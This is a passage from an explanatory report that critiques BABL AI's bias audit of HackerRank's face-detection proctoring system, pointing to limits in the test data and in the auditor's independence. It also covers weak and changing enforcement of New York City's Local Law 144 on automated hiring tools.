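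Job applicants sit in dim rooms, lean out of the frame and look down at their keyboards, so a test on clear faces may be too easy. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that researchers usually build large face collections by running a face detector over many photographs, so the detector's systematic errors affect who is included. If FairFace was built this way, the test left out many of the faces that a detector is most likely to miss.

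The test also covered only one kind of mistake, which was flagging someone wrongly. HackerRank describes no pictures of empty chairs or of two people together, so a program that never flagged anyone could have achieved the same perfect rates.

BABL AI acknowledges in its opinion that HackerRank had no self-declared ethnic labels from real candidates and that the test data were limited in amount and quality. HackerRank had said it didn't have enough of its own data to build an unbiased set. BABL AI also notes that the test counted single images, whereas the system flags a real candidate for a missing face only after many images, so it regards the rates as an extreme lower limit. Its criteria include an analysis of uncertainty, but the published tables have no error bars. BABL AI did not certify the system as free of bias.

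BABL AI was independent in the sense that its fee didn't depend on the outcome. But HackerRank chose the images and ran the test, and BABL AI checked the evidence against a list of criteria. In the audits of Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, researchers chose the images themselves and published results that the companies disliked. A vendor's one advantage over these researchers is access to pictures from actual use, but HackerRank didn't use such pictures in its test.

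### New York City's bias-audit law

BABL AI based its criteria on New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, although it took no position on whether the law covers this system. An auditor can calculate the law's selection rates and impact ratios without ground truth, so an audit can comply with the law without showing whether the tool's outputs are correct. A test that is too easy for the tool will also produce perfect ratios.

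In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* presented the law as the first of its kind in the United States and an example of cities acting without comprehensive national legislation. Enforcement has been weak, as the state comptroller concluded in December 2025.

That may be changing. In *Don't Try This in New York City*, a client alert dated 17 November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale predicts more aggressive enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for the law. The department has more money and staff, and Sam Levine, its commissioner for the past ten months, previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator. The prediction is about the department's work in general, so it is unclear how much of the new effort will go into checking bias audits.
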